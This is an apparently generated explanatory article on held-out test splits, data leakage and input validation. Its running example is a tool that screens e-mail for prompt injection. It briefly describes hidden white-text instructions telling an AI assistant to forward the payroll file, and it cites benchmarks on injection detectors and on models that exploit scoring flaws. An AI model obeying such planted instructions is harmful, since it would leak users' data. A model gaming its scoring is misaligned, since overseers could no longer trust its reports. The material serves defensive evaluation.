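# Testing a trained system with a held-out validation split, and how data leakage distorts the result

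## What a held-out split is and what it can be used for

In machine learning, developers build a system by adjusting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. The system can reproduce those examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, called a held-out split, and later test the system on them.

Held-out data is most obviously useful to developers, but outsiders use it too. A company that buys a system, or a regulator who inspects one, rarely sees the training data. The nearest substitute is often a held-out split from the same collection, or one that the outsider gathers in the same way. It supplies realistic inputs for testing the system and shows what ordinary inputs look like. How useful the data is for either purpose depends on whether information about it has already entered the system, which is called data leakage.

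### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide a dataset into a training set, a validation set, and a test set. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer uses the validation set for choices the algorithm does not make, such as how large the model should be, when training should stop, or which of several finished versions to keep. The developer tries several options and keeps the one that scores best on the validation examples. That score is partly due to luck on those particular examples, so it slightly overstates the system's performance. The developer therefore measures the chosen system again on the test set, which was not used in training or in the choice.

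The EU's AI Act also writes these distinctions into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune everything else about it, and testing data provide an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. The validation set may be separate, or it may be "part of the training data set, either as a fixed or variable split". With a variable split, different parts of the data take turns as the validation set and are used for training the rest of the time, so a developer could honestly give an outsider "validation data" on which the final system has trained.

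A held-out split is data that the developer actually kept out of training, taken from the same collection as the training data or gathered in a similar way. Outsiders usually use the validation split, partly because organisers of public benchmarks often publish its answers but withhold those for the test split.

### What else "validation" means

Software engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking whether an input has the properties needed to process it safely. *CWE-20*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers products that fail to do this. The properties may be length, type, syntax or conformance to a business rule. For example, "boat" is a well-formed word, but it is not a valid entry in a field for colours. This kind of validation involves no tuning and doesn't require a dataset.

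Medical device regulators use "validation" in a third sense. The US FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) notes that AI developers often use the word to mean tuning, whereas in the device regulations it cites, the word means confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of its intended use. The FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning in their submissions.

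People who test deep-learning systems often make test inputs by altering real ones, and then have to check that each altered input is still a fair test. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm that inspects power grids from photographs and adds artificial snow to Korean images to find out how its system would perform in Canada. Some of the altered images are plausible. In others the snow is so thick that even an expert couldn't find a fault by looking, so testers learn nothing about the system when it fails on them. According to the testing literature that Ghobari and colleagues summarise, a valid input falls within the expected distribution and satisfies the constraints that the training data define. A tester without the training data can't apply that definition directly, which is one reason to want a held-out split.

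"Input-validation set" has several of these meanings. Here it means a held-out split used to test a finished system, or to define which inputs are valid, rather than to tune the system.

### Two uses, in one example

Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant that can read e-mail and open files. Some incoming messages contain instructions meant to hijack the assistant, such as white text on a white background telling it to forward the payroll file. The company buys a screening tool that labels each message harmless or malicious before the assistant reads it. The vendor won't disclose the messages it used to train the tool, but the company has 2,200 messages that the vendor kept out of training, 2,000 harmless and 200 malicious.

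The company can use the 2,200 messages as test inputs by running them all through the tool and comparing its labels with the known answers. It can also misspell the malicious messages, translate them or bury them in a long thread, and run them again.

Or the company can set aside the 200 malicious messages and use the 2,000 harmless ones to define what should pass. It might build an input checker, which accepts or rejects each input before the system acts on it, and have it reject any message too unlike the 2,000. This requires no examples of attacks, which helps when attackers keep inventing new ones. MITRE recommends the same general strategy, called "accept known good", for ordinary software because a list of bad inputs will probably miss at least one.

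The parallel is limited because MITRE's advice assumes a specification that an input either meets or doesn't. Two thousand messages don't provide one, so someone has to choose how to measure an input's difference from them and how much difference to allow. A harmless message in Finnish may well exceed that limit. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, a 2022 study, illustrates the difficulty with handwritten digits.

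People judge images by meaning, so they still recognize a seven with faint noise behind it. An automated validator may reject the same image because it measures closeness to the training images, whose backgrounds are completely black.

### Four terms for the results

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving right answers when someone alters its inputs in ways that should not change the answer. Suppose the screening tool catches 158 of the 200 malicious messages as they stand, and 120 after the company has misspelled them. Its accuracy on those messages falls from 79% to 60%, a robustness gap of 19 percentage points. (Accuracy over all 2,200 messages would be a poor guide here, since a tool that flagged nothing at all would get 91% of them right.)

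The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless inputs that a checker or detector wrongly flags. If it flags 30 of 2,000 harmless messages, its FPR is 1.5%. At 20,000 harmless messages a day, that rate produces 300 false alarms.

Many detectors produce a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. AUC ("area under the curve") describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn malicious message scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Suppose two malicious messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The malicious message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one malicious and one harmless message, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

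A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. If 5% of harmless messages score above every malicious one and the other 95% score below every malicious one, the AUC is 0.95. But if the company can tolerate flagging only 1% of its harmless mail, it has to set the threshold among those high-scoring harmless messages, above every malicious one, and the tool catches no attacks. So testers often also report detection at 1% FPR, the share of malicious inputs a detector catches when its threshold lets it flag only 1% of harmless ones.

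Examples are exchangeable when their order carries no information. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but so are names pulled from a hat without replacement, which are not independent. Exchangeability allows a held-out sample to stand in for new inputs. Suppose we rank 99 held-out harmless messages and one new harmless message by a measure of strangeness fixed beforehand. If the messages are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of being the strangest, so a checker that rejects only messages stranger than all 99 has an expected false positive rate of 1%. If the company has opened an office in Helsinki since it collected the sample, new messages may differ systematically from the old ones, and the 1% rate is no longer guaranteed.

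### What the tester can see

What a tester can do with the split also depends on what the system outputs. If the company sees only the label "harmless" or "malicious", it can still measure accuracy and FPR, and count how many answers change when it alters the messages. It can also build a separate input checker, since that requires the messages and not the tool. But it cannot change the vendor's threshold.

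With scores or probabilities, the company can also compute an AUC, choose its own threshold, and distinguish a message that the tool barely let through from one that it passed with near certainty. It can compare the system's confidence on data that may have been in training with its confidence on data that certainly weren't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, for language models, probabilities let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of by repeated sampling.

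Internal activations are the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. The tester can use them to check whether a new message resembles the held-out harmless ones in the system's own representation, where two messages with similar wording may be far apart. With access to gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, the tester can also search for damaging alterations instead of guessing.

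A tester needs access to the training data to look directly for examples shared with the held-out split. This is separate from access to the system itself. A vendor could publish every training message but offer the tool as a service that returns only labels, or give full access to the network and keep the data secret.

These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but the names are of limited help because authors disagree about where training data belongs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, with documentation and source code. Charnock and colleagues also treat information about training data as a separate dimension, with controlled querying of the datasets at the high-access end. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding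 the training data, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it. *AI Forensics* also treats a business that deploys someone else's model as the standard grey-box investigator, because the business holds the logs and prompts. By that definition the company in the example has grey-box access, but on Charnock and colleagues' scale a tool that returns only labels is a black box. It is safer to list what the tester can see.

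### Leakage and overlap

Leakage is any path by which information about the evaluation data reaches the system or the choices made in building it. Overlap is a narrower term for content that the held-out and training data share, whether as exact copies, near copies or inputs from the same source or generator. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, group eight types of leakage under three headings: no clean separation between training and test data, features the model should not have had, and test data not drawn from the population the claim is about. Three routes matter most for an outsider with a finished system and a held-out split, and they do not match those headings one to one.

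The simplest form of leakage is when the same examples appear in both the training data and the test data. For example, the vendor may have trained the tool on a public collection of attacks that is also the source of 60 of the company's 200 malicious messages. If the tool catches all 60 of those and 70% of the other 140, it catches 158 in total. The company then measures a detection rate of 79%, but the rate for attacks that were not in the tool's training data is 70%.

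Even after every copy is removed, information can leak by the second route, a shared source or generator. If the vendor and the company both produced their attacks by filling in the same twenty templates, the tool can succeed by recognising the templates, even though no message repeats. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) describes the same problem in a dataset of six people making rescue gestures. The dataset's creators split it at random by video frame, 90% for training and 10% for testing. The same people therefore appear in both sets, and a classifier can score better by learning how those six move. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that dependence between training and test samples is harmless if the claim is about data with the same dependence. The split is therefore a fair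 test of a system that will only serve those six people, but not of a rescue drone that has to read strangers' gestures.

The remaining kind of leakage needs no shared content. It happens when someone uses the held-out data to make decisions. Suppose the vendor has twenty versions of the tool, each of which would catch 70% of attacks in the long run, and keeps the one that does best on the 200 malicious messages. Chance moves each score by about three percentage points, so if the versions err independently, the winner will score around 76%. The company can distort its own results in the same way. If it sets its checker's threshold so that exactly 1% of the 2,000 harmless messages fail, the 1% results from that choice, and only harmless messages that played no part in it can be used to measure the true false-positive rate.

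## Building the split and judging whether it can tell you anything

A held-out test supports a claim about a system only if the test inputs are new to the system, resemble the inputs the claim is about, are correctly labeled, are numerous enough, and have not already been used to make decisions about the system.

If the vendor trained the company's screening tool on some of the 2,200 test messages, a high score may only show that the tool memorized them. If all 200 malicious messages are crude phishing attempts, the company learns how well the tool catches crude phishing, but not how well it catches instructions hidden in calendar invitations. If some harmless messages are labelled as malicious, the tool's correct decisions on them count as errors. With 20 malicious messages instead of 200, catching one more would raise the detection rate by five percentage points. And if the company picked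 this tool over its competitors because it did best on these messages, its score is partly luck.

The company can't check all of these conditions by reading the messages. It needs records to establish whether the vendor trained on them or a colleague used them last spring to set a threshold. The conditions can also conflict. Messages that the company writes for the test are new to the tool, but they may look nothing like what attackers send. Real messages that arrive after the tool's release are usually a better choice, although some will be forwarded copies of older ones.

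### Splitting by person

The simplest split assigns each input to one side at random. This works if the inputs are unrelated. Often they come in groups, such as frames from one video or paraphrases of one sentence, and a random split then puts members of the same group on both sides. To prevent this, developers assign each group entirely to one side. How they should group the inputs depends on what they want to claim. They need to split by person to claim that the system works on new people, or by time to claim that it will work on next year's data.

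The rescue-gesture system that Varga examined probably had this problem. Liu and Szirányi, who built it, reported over 99% accuracy in recognising ten gestures on both the training and test data. Varga infers that they split the data by frame rather than by person, because the test set was only 10% of the data and holding out even one of the six people would have taken about 17%.

Varga did not retrain the system on five people and test it on the sixth, so the critique gives no figure for how accurately the system recognizes gestures from someone it wasn't trained on. Varga also points out that accuracy was slightly higher on the test data than on the training data, but this is weaker evidence of leakage because techniques that lower a network's accuracy only during training can produce the same pattern. HaGRID, a public collection of about 1.1 million gesture images, avoids putting the same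 person in both training and test data by splitting its images by user, with 76% for training, 9% for validation and 15% for testing.

Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, made the missing comparison for a related task, recognising activities such as walking and sitting from a smartphone's motion sensors. Pebrianto trained the same neural network under both kinds of split and measured macro-F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms for each activity and then averages over the activities. On a dataset of 30 people, macro-F1 was 0.967 with a random split and 0.935 with a grouped split, in which no person appeared on both sides. On a dataset of 89 people, it was 0.894 with a random split and 0.801 with a grouped one. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was roughly twice as large with the grouped split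 on both datasets. The size of the effect is uncertain because Pebrianto compared the splits for only one of eight models, and grouped scores on the larger dataset varied widely between test groups (a standard deviation of 0.107).

The effect can be much larger when each person has only one label, because a system can then get the label right by recognising the person. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with a teaching scenario that resembles brain recordings, with 20 segments from each of 30 subjects, 15 positive and 15 negative. Accuracy is 97.0% when the segments are split at random and 71.0% when each subject is left out in turn. The 71.0% is an average over subjects whose individual accuracies range from 50% to 95%, so testers should report results for each group as well as the average.

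Random splitting does not always inflate a score. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared random splits of satellite images with splits that kept all the patches of a scene together, using 30 of each kind. Mean AUC was 0.913 with random splits and 0.903 with grouped splits, and the random split scored higher in only 20 of the 30 runs.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations to detect when a passage conflicts with what the model has memorised. The examples came in near-identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the classifier had trained on a near-copy of the test example with the opposite label. Its accuracy was 0.244 under the random split, well below chance, compared with 0.56 when pairs stayed together.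 A tester therefore can't correct a random-split score by subtracting a standard amount.

### Splitting by time and source

The unit of splitting changes what the test measures. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) tested classifiers that assign a product code to each line of a purchase order, using 1.26 million lines released by two US state governments. Gupta split the data four ways: at random, by item description, by time and by supplier.

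Organisations keep buying the same things, so under the random split about 61% of test lines had a description that also appeared in the training data. On the California data, the best of the simpler classifiers got 56.0% of the repeated descriptions right but only 31.9% of the new ones. A single accuracy figure averages these two results, so it doesn't measure accuracy on either group.

Splitting by description shows how a classifier handles new items. Splitting by time is closer to ordinary use, and splitting by supplier is closer to use by a new customer whose suppliers are unfamiliar to the classifier. The time and supplier splits both leave some descriptions on both sides. Gupta measures these repeats but keeps them because they also occur in practice.

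Gupta also compared the benchmark with a commercial product in use at three organisations, where human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggestions for new descriptions. This is much closer to the benchmark's 31.9% accuracy on new descriptions than to its 56.0% on repeated ones. The match is only rough support, because Gupta works for the company that makes the product and a reviewer can accept a wrong suggestion.

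A split by time sometimes needs a gap between the training and validation data. Suppose each label records whether a customer leaves within 30 days. Labels for examples from the last 30 days before the cut-off then depend on events after it, so the developer should drop those examples from the training data.

Splitting by source is still necessary after removing duplicates. In *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (2026), 96.6% of test records shared a group with some training record under a random split. Merging the repeated records changed R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, by at most 0.005. Splitting by group lowered R² by about ten times as much. Leave-one-dataset-out testing goes further and holds out an entire dataset at a time.

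### Splitting by template family

Collections of attacks on language models contain many related examples, because their makers often produce new attacks by rewording old ones. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark for screening tools like the company's. Many of its prompts are paraphrases that a language model wrote from a seed example, and others are seeds disguised with character substitutions. Shire and Kim grouped the prompts into families by seed before splitting them, and kept each family in the same set. They divided the 35,000 prompts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing.

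The rule stops a detector from getting credit for catching a new attack when it flags a paraphrase of one it trained on. Shire and Kim's *PIDS-Bench* does not report how detectors would have scored on a random split, so it doesn't show how much the rule matters.

The rule also can't remove a style that different families share because the same model wrote them. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 score of 0.997 on template-derived test prompts and 0.983 on prompts from outside sources. They therefore treat detection rates for the two most template-dependent attack types as upper bounds.

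What counts as a family depends on how the data came about:

- *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses answers from 16 models to the same set of harmful questions, and keeps all answers to one question together.
- *RH-Detect* (2026) concerns models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. It groups examples by prompt, because one prompt may have both a cheating and an honest continuation.
- *DriftNet* (2026) keeps task templates apart, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the task.

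After grouping, it is worth checking how similar the two sides of the split still are. *Not Safe for All* (2026) keeps each prompt on the same side as its five dialect paraphrases, then compares the two sides by the short sequences they share. The most similar pair scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 means that all the sequences match. Such checks can miss paraphrases. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) presents a dataset of patients' complaints in Kinyarwanda, in which the first-person and third-person versions of "fever with a rash" begin with different letters.

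A company that buys a finished tool can't change the vendor's split, but it can ask which sources and template families the vendor used, or collect inputs the vendor could not have had, such as attacks on the company's own staff since the tool's release. If the company uses half of its own messages to set a threshold and the other half to measure the false-positive rate, it should keep related messages, such as those in one e-mail thread, in the same half.

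### Checking the labels

If 2% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, a perfect system scores 98%. The tester can't use the score alone to tell it apart from a system that makes real mistakes.

Gupta calculated how severe this limit can be. In the California data, buyers often gave the same description different product codes. If "printer supplies" appears ten times, with one code on six lines and another on four, a classifier that sees only the description can get at most six right. Adding up the most common code for every description gives a maximum accuracy of 79.4%. In the Washington data, where descriptions are much longer, the maximum is 98.4%. An accuracy of 78% would be nearly perfect on the first dataset and poor on the second. (Some of the conflicts aren't mistakes, because California kept only the first code when an order had several.)

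A tester can estimate the label-error rate by relabelling a random sample. Shire and Kim did this for a set of harmless prompts about security topics, which a good detector should let through. One annotator reviewed 200 of them and judged three not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who saw neither the original labels nor the detectors' output, agreed with the first on 199 of the 200. Shire and Kim treat the single disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.8%.

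But disagreement between annotators is not the same as label error, because two annotators can agree that a label is wrong. Based on the three reclassified prompts, the estimated error rate is 1.5%, and the same method gives an interval from about 0.5% to 4.3%. Even 4.3% is far too small to explain why the three detectors Shire and Kim trained flagged 38% to 47% of the full set.

### How many inputs are enough

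Suppose a system gets 450 of 500 independent inputs right. Its accuracy on this sample is 90%, but another 500 inputs would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of inputs. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 2.6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

The margin of error on a rate depends on the number of inputs used to calculate that rate. The company's tool caught 158 of 200 malicious messages, so its detection rate is 79%, plus or minus 5.6 points. Only malicious messages count toward that rate, so the 2,000 harmless ones don't narrow its margin. The harmless messages determine the false-positive rate, which is 1.5%, plus or minus about 0.5 points, based on 30 false alarms.

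The formula fails when a system makes no mistakes, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, we can calculate how high the failure rate could be without making a clean run surprising. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in 300 independent inputs is (1 − f)^300, which falls to 5% when f is about 1%. So a system with no failures in 300 inputs could still have a failure rate of about 1%, or 200 failures a day if it handles 20,000 messages a day. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of inputs.

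All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. If the 500 inputs are 10 from each of 50 sources, a system that fails on one input from a source is more likely to fail on the others. Let ρ be the correlation between results within a source, and m the number of inputs per source. The variance of a source's total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the inputs were independent. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this factor is 3.7. The 500 inputs therefore give about as much information as 500/3.7 ≈ 135 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.6 to about 5 points.

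For a measured accuracy of 90% and ρ = 0.3, different ways of collecting the data compare as follows:

| Sources | Inputs per source | Total inputs | Effective size | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 4.8 |

Doubling the number of inputs per source barely helps. With 50 sources and this correlation, the effective size stays below 50/0.3, or about 167, however many inputs the tester adds. Spreading the same 500 inputs over twice as many sources helps much more.

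Generated data makes this easy to overlook. Bayizere's project required one million examples, and a program produced them in 130 seconds by adding different openings and endings to a small stock of phrases. In a later version, one sentence about fever and a rash became 446 examples, all with the same label. Bayizere counts these as a single observation. The evaluation set had 17,942 examples built from nine sentences. Even if results for examples from the same sentence had a correlation of only 0.3, the set would be worth at most 30 independent inputs. Bayizere's acceptance check counts distinct sentences, and it returned no verdict.

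A tester who doesn't know the correlation can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing whole sources at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. The spread of these scores accounts for the clustering, but it is unreliable when there are only a handful of sources.

### Comparing two systems on the same inputs

Testing two systems on the same inputs usually shows which is better with fewer examples than testing each on its own sample.

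Suppose tool A gets 450 of 500 messages right and tool B gets 465. If each was tested on a different set of 500 messages, the 95% interval for B's three-point lead would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, so A might still be the better tool. Now suppose both were tested on the same 500 messages. Both are right on 440 and both are wrong on 25. Of the remaining 35, only B is right on 25 and only A is right on 10.

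The tools do equally well on 465 messages, so those don't favour either. If the tools were equally good, each of the other 35 would be like a coin toss, and 35 tosses split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10 only about 1.7% of the time. The interval for B's lead narrows to roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points. To get an interval this narrow with separate samples, the company would need about 1,120 messages for each tool.

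Testing both tools on the same messages helps because some messages are hard for any tool, and with separate samples one tool may happen to get more of them. This pairing gains nothing if the two tools' errors are unrelated. The same method works for comparing results on a message with results on an altered version of it.

Pairing does not cancel out leakage, because one system may benefit from it more than another. On one of Gupta's datasets, a trained neural network and a simple lookup of the most similar known item did not clearly differ under the random split, but the network led by 2.3 to 3.6 points under the other three splits. *Refnd* (2026) found the reverse when predicting how well short protein fragments kill microbes. A neural network's lead over a simpler model, in the correlation between predicted and actual potency, shrank from 0.065 under a random split to 0.022 under a stricter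 one.

The tester also has to decide what to pair. Shire and Kim trained a detector five times with extra harmless examples and five times without. Its average false-positive rate on harmless prompts from public sources was 46.1% without the extra examples and 39.0% with them. When they resampled the prompts, the 95% interval for the reduction was 5.8 to 8.4 points, well above zero, but that interval applies only to those particular trained detectors. To judge whether the extra examples help in general, they compared the five pairs of training runs. That comparison had only five observations, and a difference this large would have arisen by chance about 13% of the time.

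### What to record

The tester should start a log when creating the split and record where each input came from, who labelled it, and which person, source or template family it belongs to. The tester should also record the date each input first existed, which may be long before it was downloaded. Comparing these dates with the vendor's training period is often the easiest way to show that the system can't have been trained on an input.

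The log should include a hash of each file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Shire and Kim published hashes of their splits so that others can detect later changes. Where a licence forbids republishing a prompt, they replaced the text with its hash, which anyone with a licensed copy can use to find the matching text. The company could similarly send hashes of its messages to the vendor to compare with the training data, although this would reveal only exact copies and the company would have to trust the vendor's answer.

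A hash can't show who has read a file, so the log also needs to list everyone with access. This includes the vendor if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, because every test sends the inputs there. The vendor could train the next version on those inputs unless the contract forbids it.

Finally, the tester should record the date, person, system version, inputs, results and any decision that followed for every use of the split. Informal uses count too. If an engineer reads the tool's mistakes and then changes a setting, those messages have influenced the system even if nobody calculated a score.

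A log is useful only if someone acts on it. Bayizere's first dataset came with an automatically generated log, which showed from the beginning that every example in one evaluation split used phrases that were also in the training data. People read two other fields, which correctly showed zero, and overlooked that one. A simple safeguard is to have the evaluation program check the log and not run if a hash doesn't match or the recorded overlap is above an agreed limit.

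## Using held-out data to decide which inputs are valid

An input checker scores how strange an input is and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. A tester can get both the scoring method and the threshold from held-out data by dividing the data into parts.

Suppose the company wants a checker of its own to run alongside the vendor's tool, and has its 2,000 harmless messages to build it from. It could proceed as follows:

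1. Use 500 messages to define the score. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and the strangeness of a new message is its distance from the most similar of the 500.
2. Compute this score for another 999 messages.
3. Set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless messages should exceed it.
4. Run the checker on the remaining 501 messages and on some recent ones, and count the false alarms.

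About five false alarms among the 501 messages would suggest that the company did the first three steps correctly. But those messages come from the same collection as the 999, so only the recent messages can show whether the threshold suits the mail the company receives now.

### The conformal p-value

Statisticians use a conformal p-value to express how strange a new input is compared with held-out ones:

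p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose the checker flags every message with a p-value of 1% or less. With n = 999 held-out scores, it flags a message when at most 9 of them equal or exceed the message's score, because (1 + 9)/1,000 is exactly 1%.

This limits false alarms for the same reason as with the sample of 99 messages. If the new message is harmless and exchangeable with the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The checker flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000. Ties can only lower this probability, because a held-out score equal to the new one counts as reaching it and so raises p.

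The limit on false alarms holds even if the score is poor. If the company scored messages by their length, it would still get at most 1% false alarms on average, but it would catch few attacks. Since p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), the checker can't flag anything at 1% with fewer than 99 held-out scores.

### Scores from data the checker was fitted on

The company needs separate messages to compute the threshold and can't reuse the 500 that define the score. Each of those 500 is at distance zero from itself, so the threshold would be zero and the checker would reject every message that wasn't an exact copy of one of them.

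The problem is usually less extreme. A model trained to reproduce certain images also adjusts to their peculiarities, so it reproduces them a little better than new images of the same kind. This makes their strangeness scores too low, so a threshold based on those scores is also too low, and too many valid new inputs exceed it. The proof fails because the new input can now be distinguished from the others as the only one the model wasn't fitted to.

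*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, includes this condition in its definition of the p-value: the training of the score must be independent of the calibration data, meaning the examples that new inputs are compared with. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, meet the condition by splitting a clean sample in two, fitting the score on one part and calibrating on the other. (On their scores low values are strange, so their formula counts the held-out scores at or below the new one.)

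Some checkers do use training data to set the threshold. SelfOracle, an anomaly detector originally built for self-driving cars, fits a smooth curve, the Gamma distribution, to the model's errors on its training data. The tester then uses the curve to choose a threshold that the desired share of errors would exceed. The tester can aim for a false-alarm rate of 0.01% this way, whereas the conformal method would need at least 9,999 held-out examples to do so. But the actual rate will match the target only if the curve is accurate far into its tail and errors on new inputs resemble errors on the training data.

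### How much the false-alarm rate varies

The 1% limit is an average over all the samples of 999 messages that the company might have drawn, but the company has only one. If that sample contains few odd messages, the threshold will be too low for as long as the company uses it.

According to Bates and colleagues, for independent examples and scores without ties, the checker's true false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the target rate, rounded down. For n = 999 and a 1% target, ℓ is 10 and the mean is 1%, but the central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%. At 20,000 harmless messages a day, that is about 100 to 340 false alarms.

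The company can protect itself with a stricter rule that flags a message only when at most 5 held-out scores reach that message's score. This lowers the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% from about 46% to about 7%, but the checker will also catch fewer attacks. Bates and colleagues give a more general correction that covers every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

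Even an actual false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high when attacks are rare. If 20 attacks arrive among 20,000 harmless messages and the checker catches them all, about 200 of its 220 flags are still false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bates and colleagues prove works with conformal p-values, limits the expected share of flags that are false. It uses a cut-off only if the harmless messages expected to score above it are a small enough fraction of all the messages that do. With 999 held-out scores, about 20 of the day's harmless messages will score above all of them. To keep false flags to 10% at that cut-off, at least 200 messages would have to score that high, but even with all 20 attacks the total would be only about 40. The company would need a larger held-out sample, which allows a stricter cut-off.

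Other standard methods fail because every p-value depends on the same held-out scores. One is Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration sample, this test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Distribution-aware input validation

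Software testers face a similar problem when a program generates their test inputs, because they need to discard the invalid ones. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) proposed a checker for this, which later work calls DAIV (distribution-aware input validation).

DAIV uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a low-dimensional probability distribution, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from a sample of that distribution. Dola and colleagues train the autoencoder on the same data as the system under test, so it should assign a high probability to rebuilding images that resemble the training data and a low probability to rebuilding others.

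To set the threshold, they also need an anomaly set, made up of images that are certainly invalid. They used pictures of clothing for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They tried many thresholds on the valid and invalid images and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which is high only if a checker both catches most anomalies and raises few false alarms. On MNIST, the chosen threshold wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid images and wrongly accepted 1.4% of anomalies. On SVHN, the rates were 2.4% and 6.2%. These rates are probably slightly optimistic, because they were measured on the same images used to choose the thresholds.

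Dola and colleagues then applied DAIV to the output of three test generators, and it classified 42% of the generated tests as invalid on average. The share varied greatly with the generator and the settings. DAIV rejected every test from DeepConcolic. On MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of the tests that DeepXplore made by covering part of an image with a patch, but fewer than 1% of those made by blacking out small squares.

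The result also depends on the generative model behind the checker. Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++, which calculates an image's probability directly. On MNIST, the PixelCNN++ and autoencoder checkers both separated digits from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99. But PixelCNN++ rejected all the MNIST tests from DLFuzz, a generator that adds small disturbances to an image, while the autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of those made for three of the classifiers and fewer than 1% of those made for the fourth. A tester therefore can't use a checker's accuracy on obvious anomalies to predict how it will treat subtly altered inputs, which are the ones testers most need it for.

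Generative models sometimes assign a higher probability to the wrong kind of data. Dola and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to the pictures it was trained on. They chose MNIST and SVHN partly because models trained on those datasets don't have this problem, so the error rates they report may not carry over to other data.

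### Comparison with human judges

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with 220 people recruited online. Two people judged each generated image, and the researchers discarded any on which they disagreed. The checkers agreed with people 78% of the time, averaged over three datasets. The dataset averages ranged from 67% for DAIV on MNIST to 87% for both checkers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

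This result overstates how well the checkers work, because people considered most of the images valid and a checker can score well by accepting nearly everything. On MNIST, both checkers accepted all 19 images that people judged invalid. DAIV rejected 138 images and SelfOracle rejected 60, but people had recognised all of these images as digits. On ImageNet, both checkers accepted every image, including six that people judged invalid. DAIV did better on SVHN, where it rejected 40 of 70 invalid images, but it also rejected 78 valid ones.

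Part of the disagreement is about what "valid" means. Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid if a person can confidently recognise what it shows. DAIV estimates whether the system trained on anything similar. A digit on a grey background is valid by the first definition but may not be by the second. For someone testing whether a system can read digits, human judgement is the better standard. Similarity to the training data matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system's answer, because a system may be unreliable on images unlike its training data even when people find them easy to recognise.

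Neither checker tests whether an altered image still has its original label. On SVHN, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their label. People accepted 90% of the house numbers produced by a generator called Sinvad, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed the original digit. If a generator turns a five into a one, the tester shouldn't count an answer of "one" as an error.

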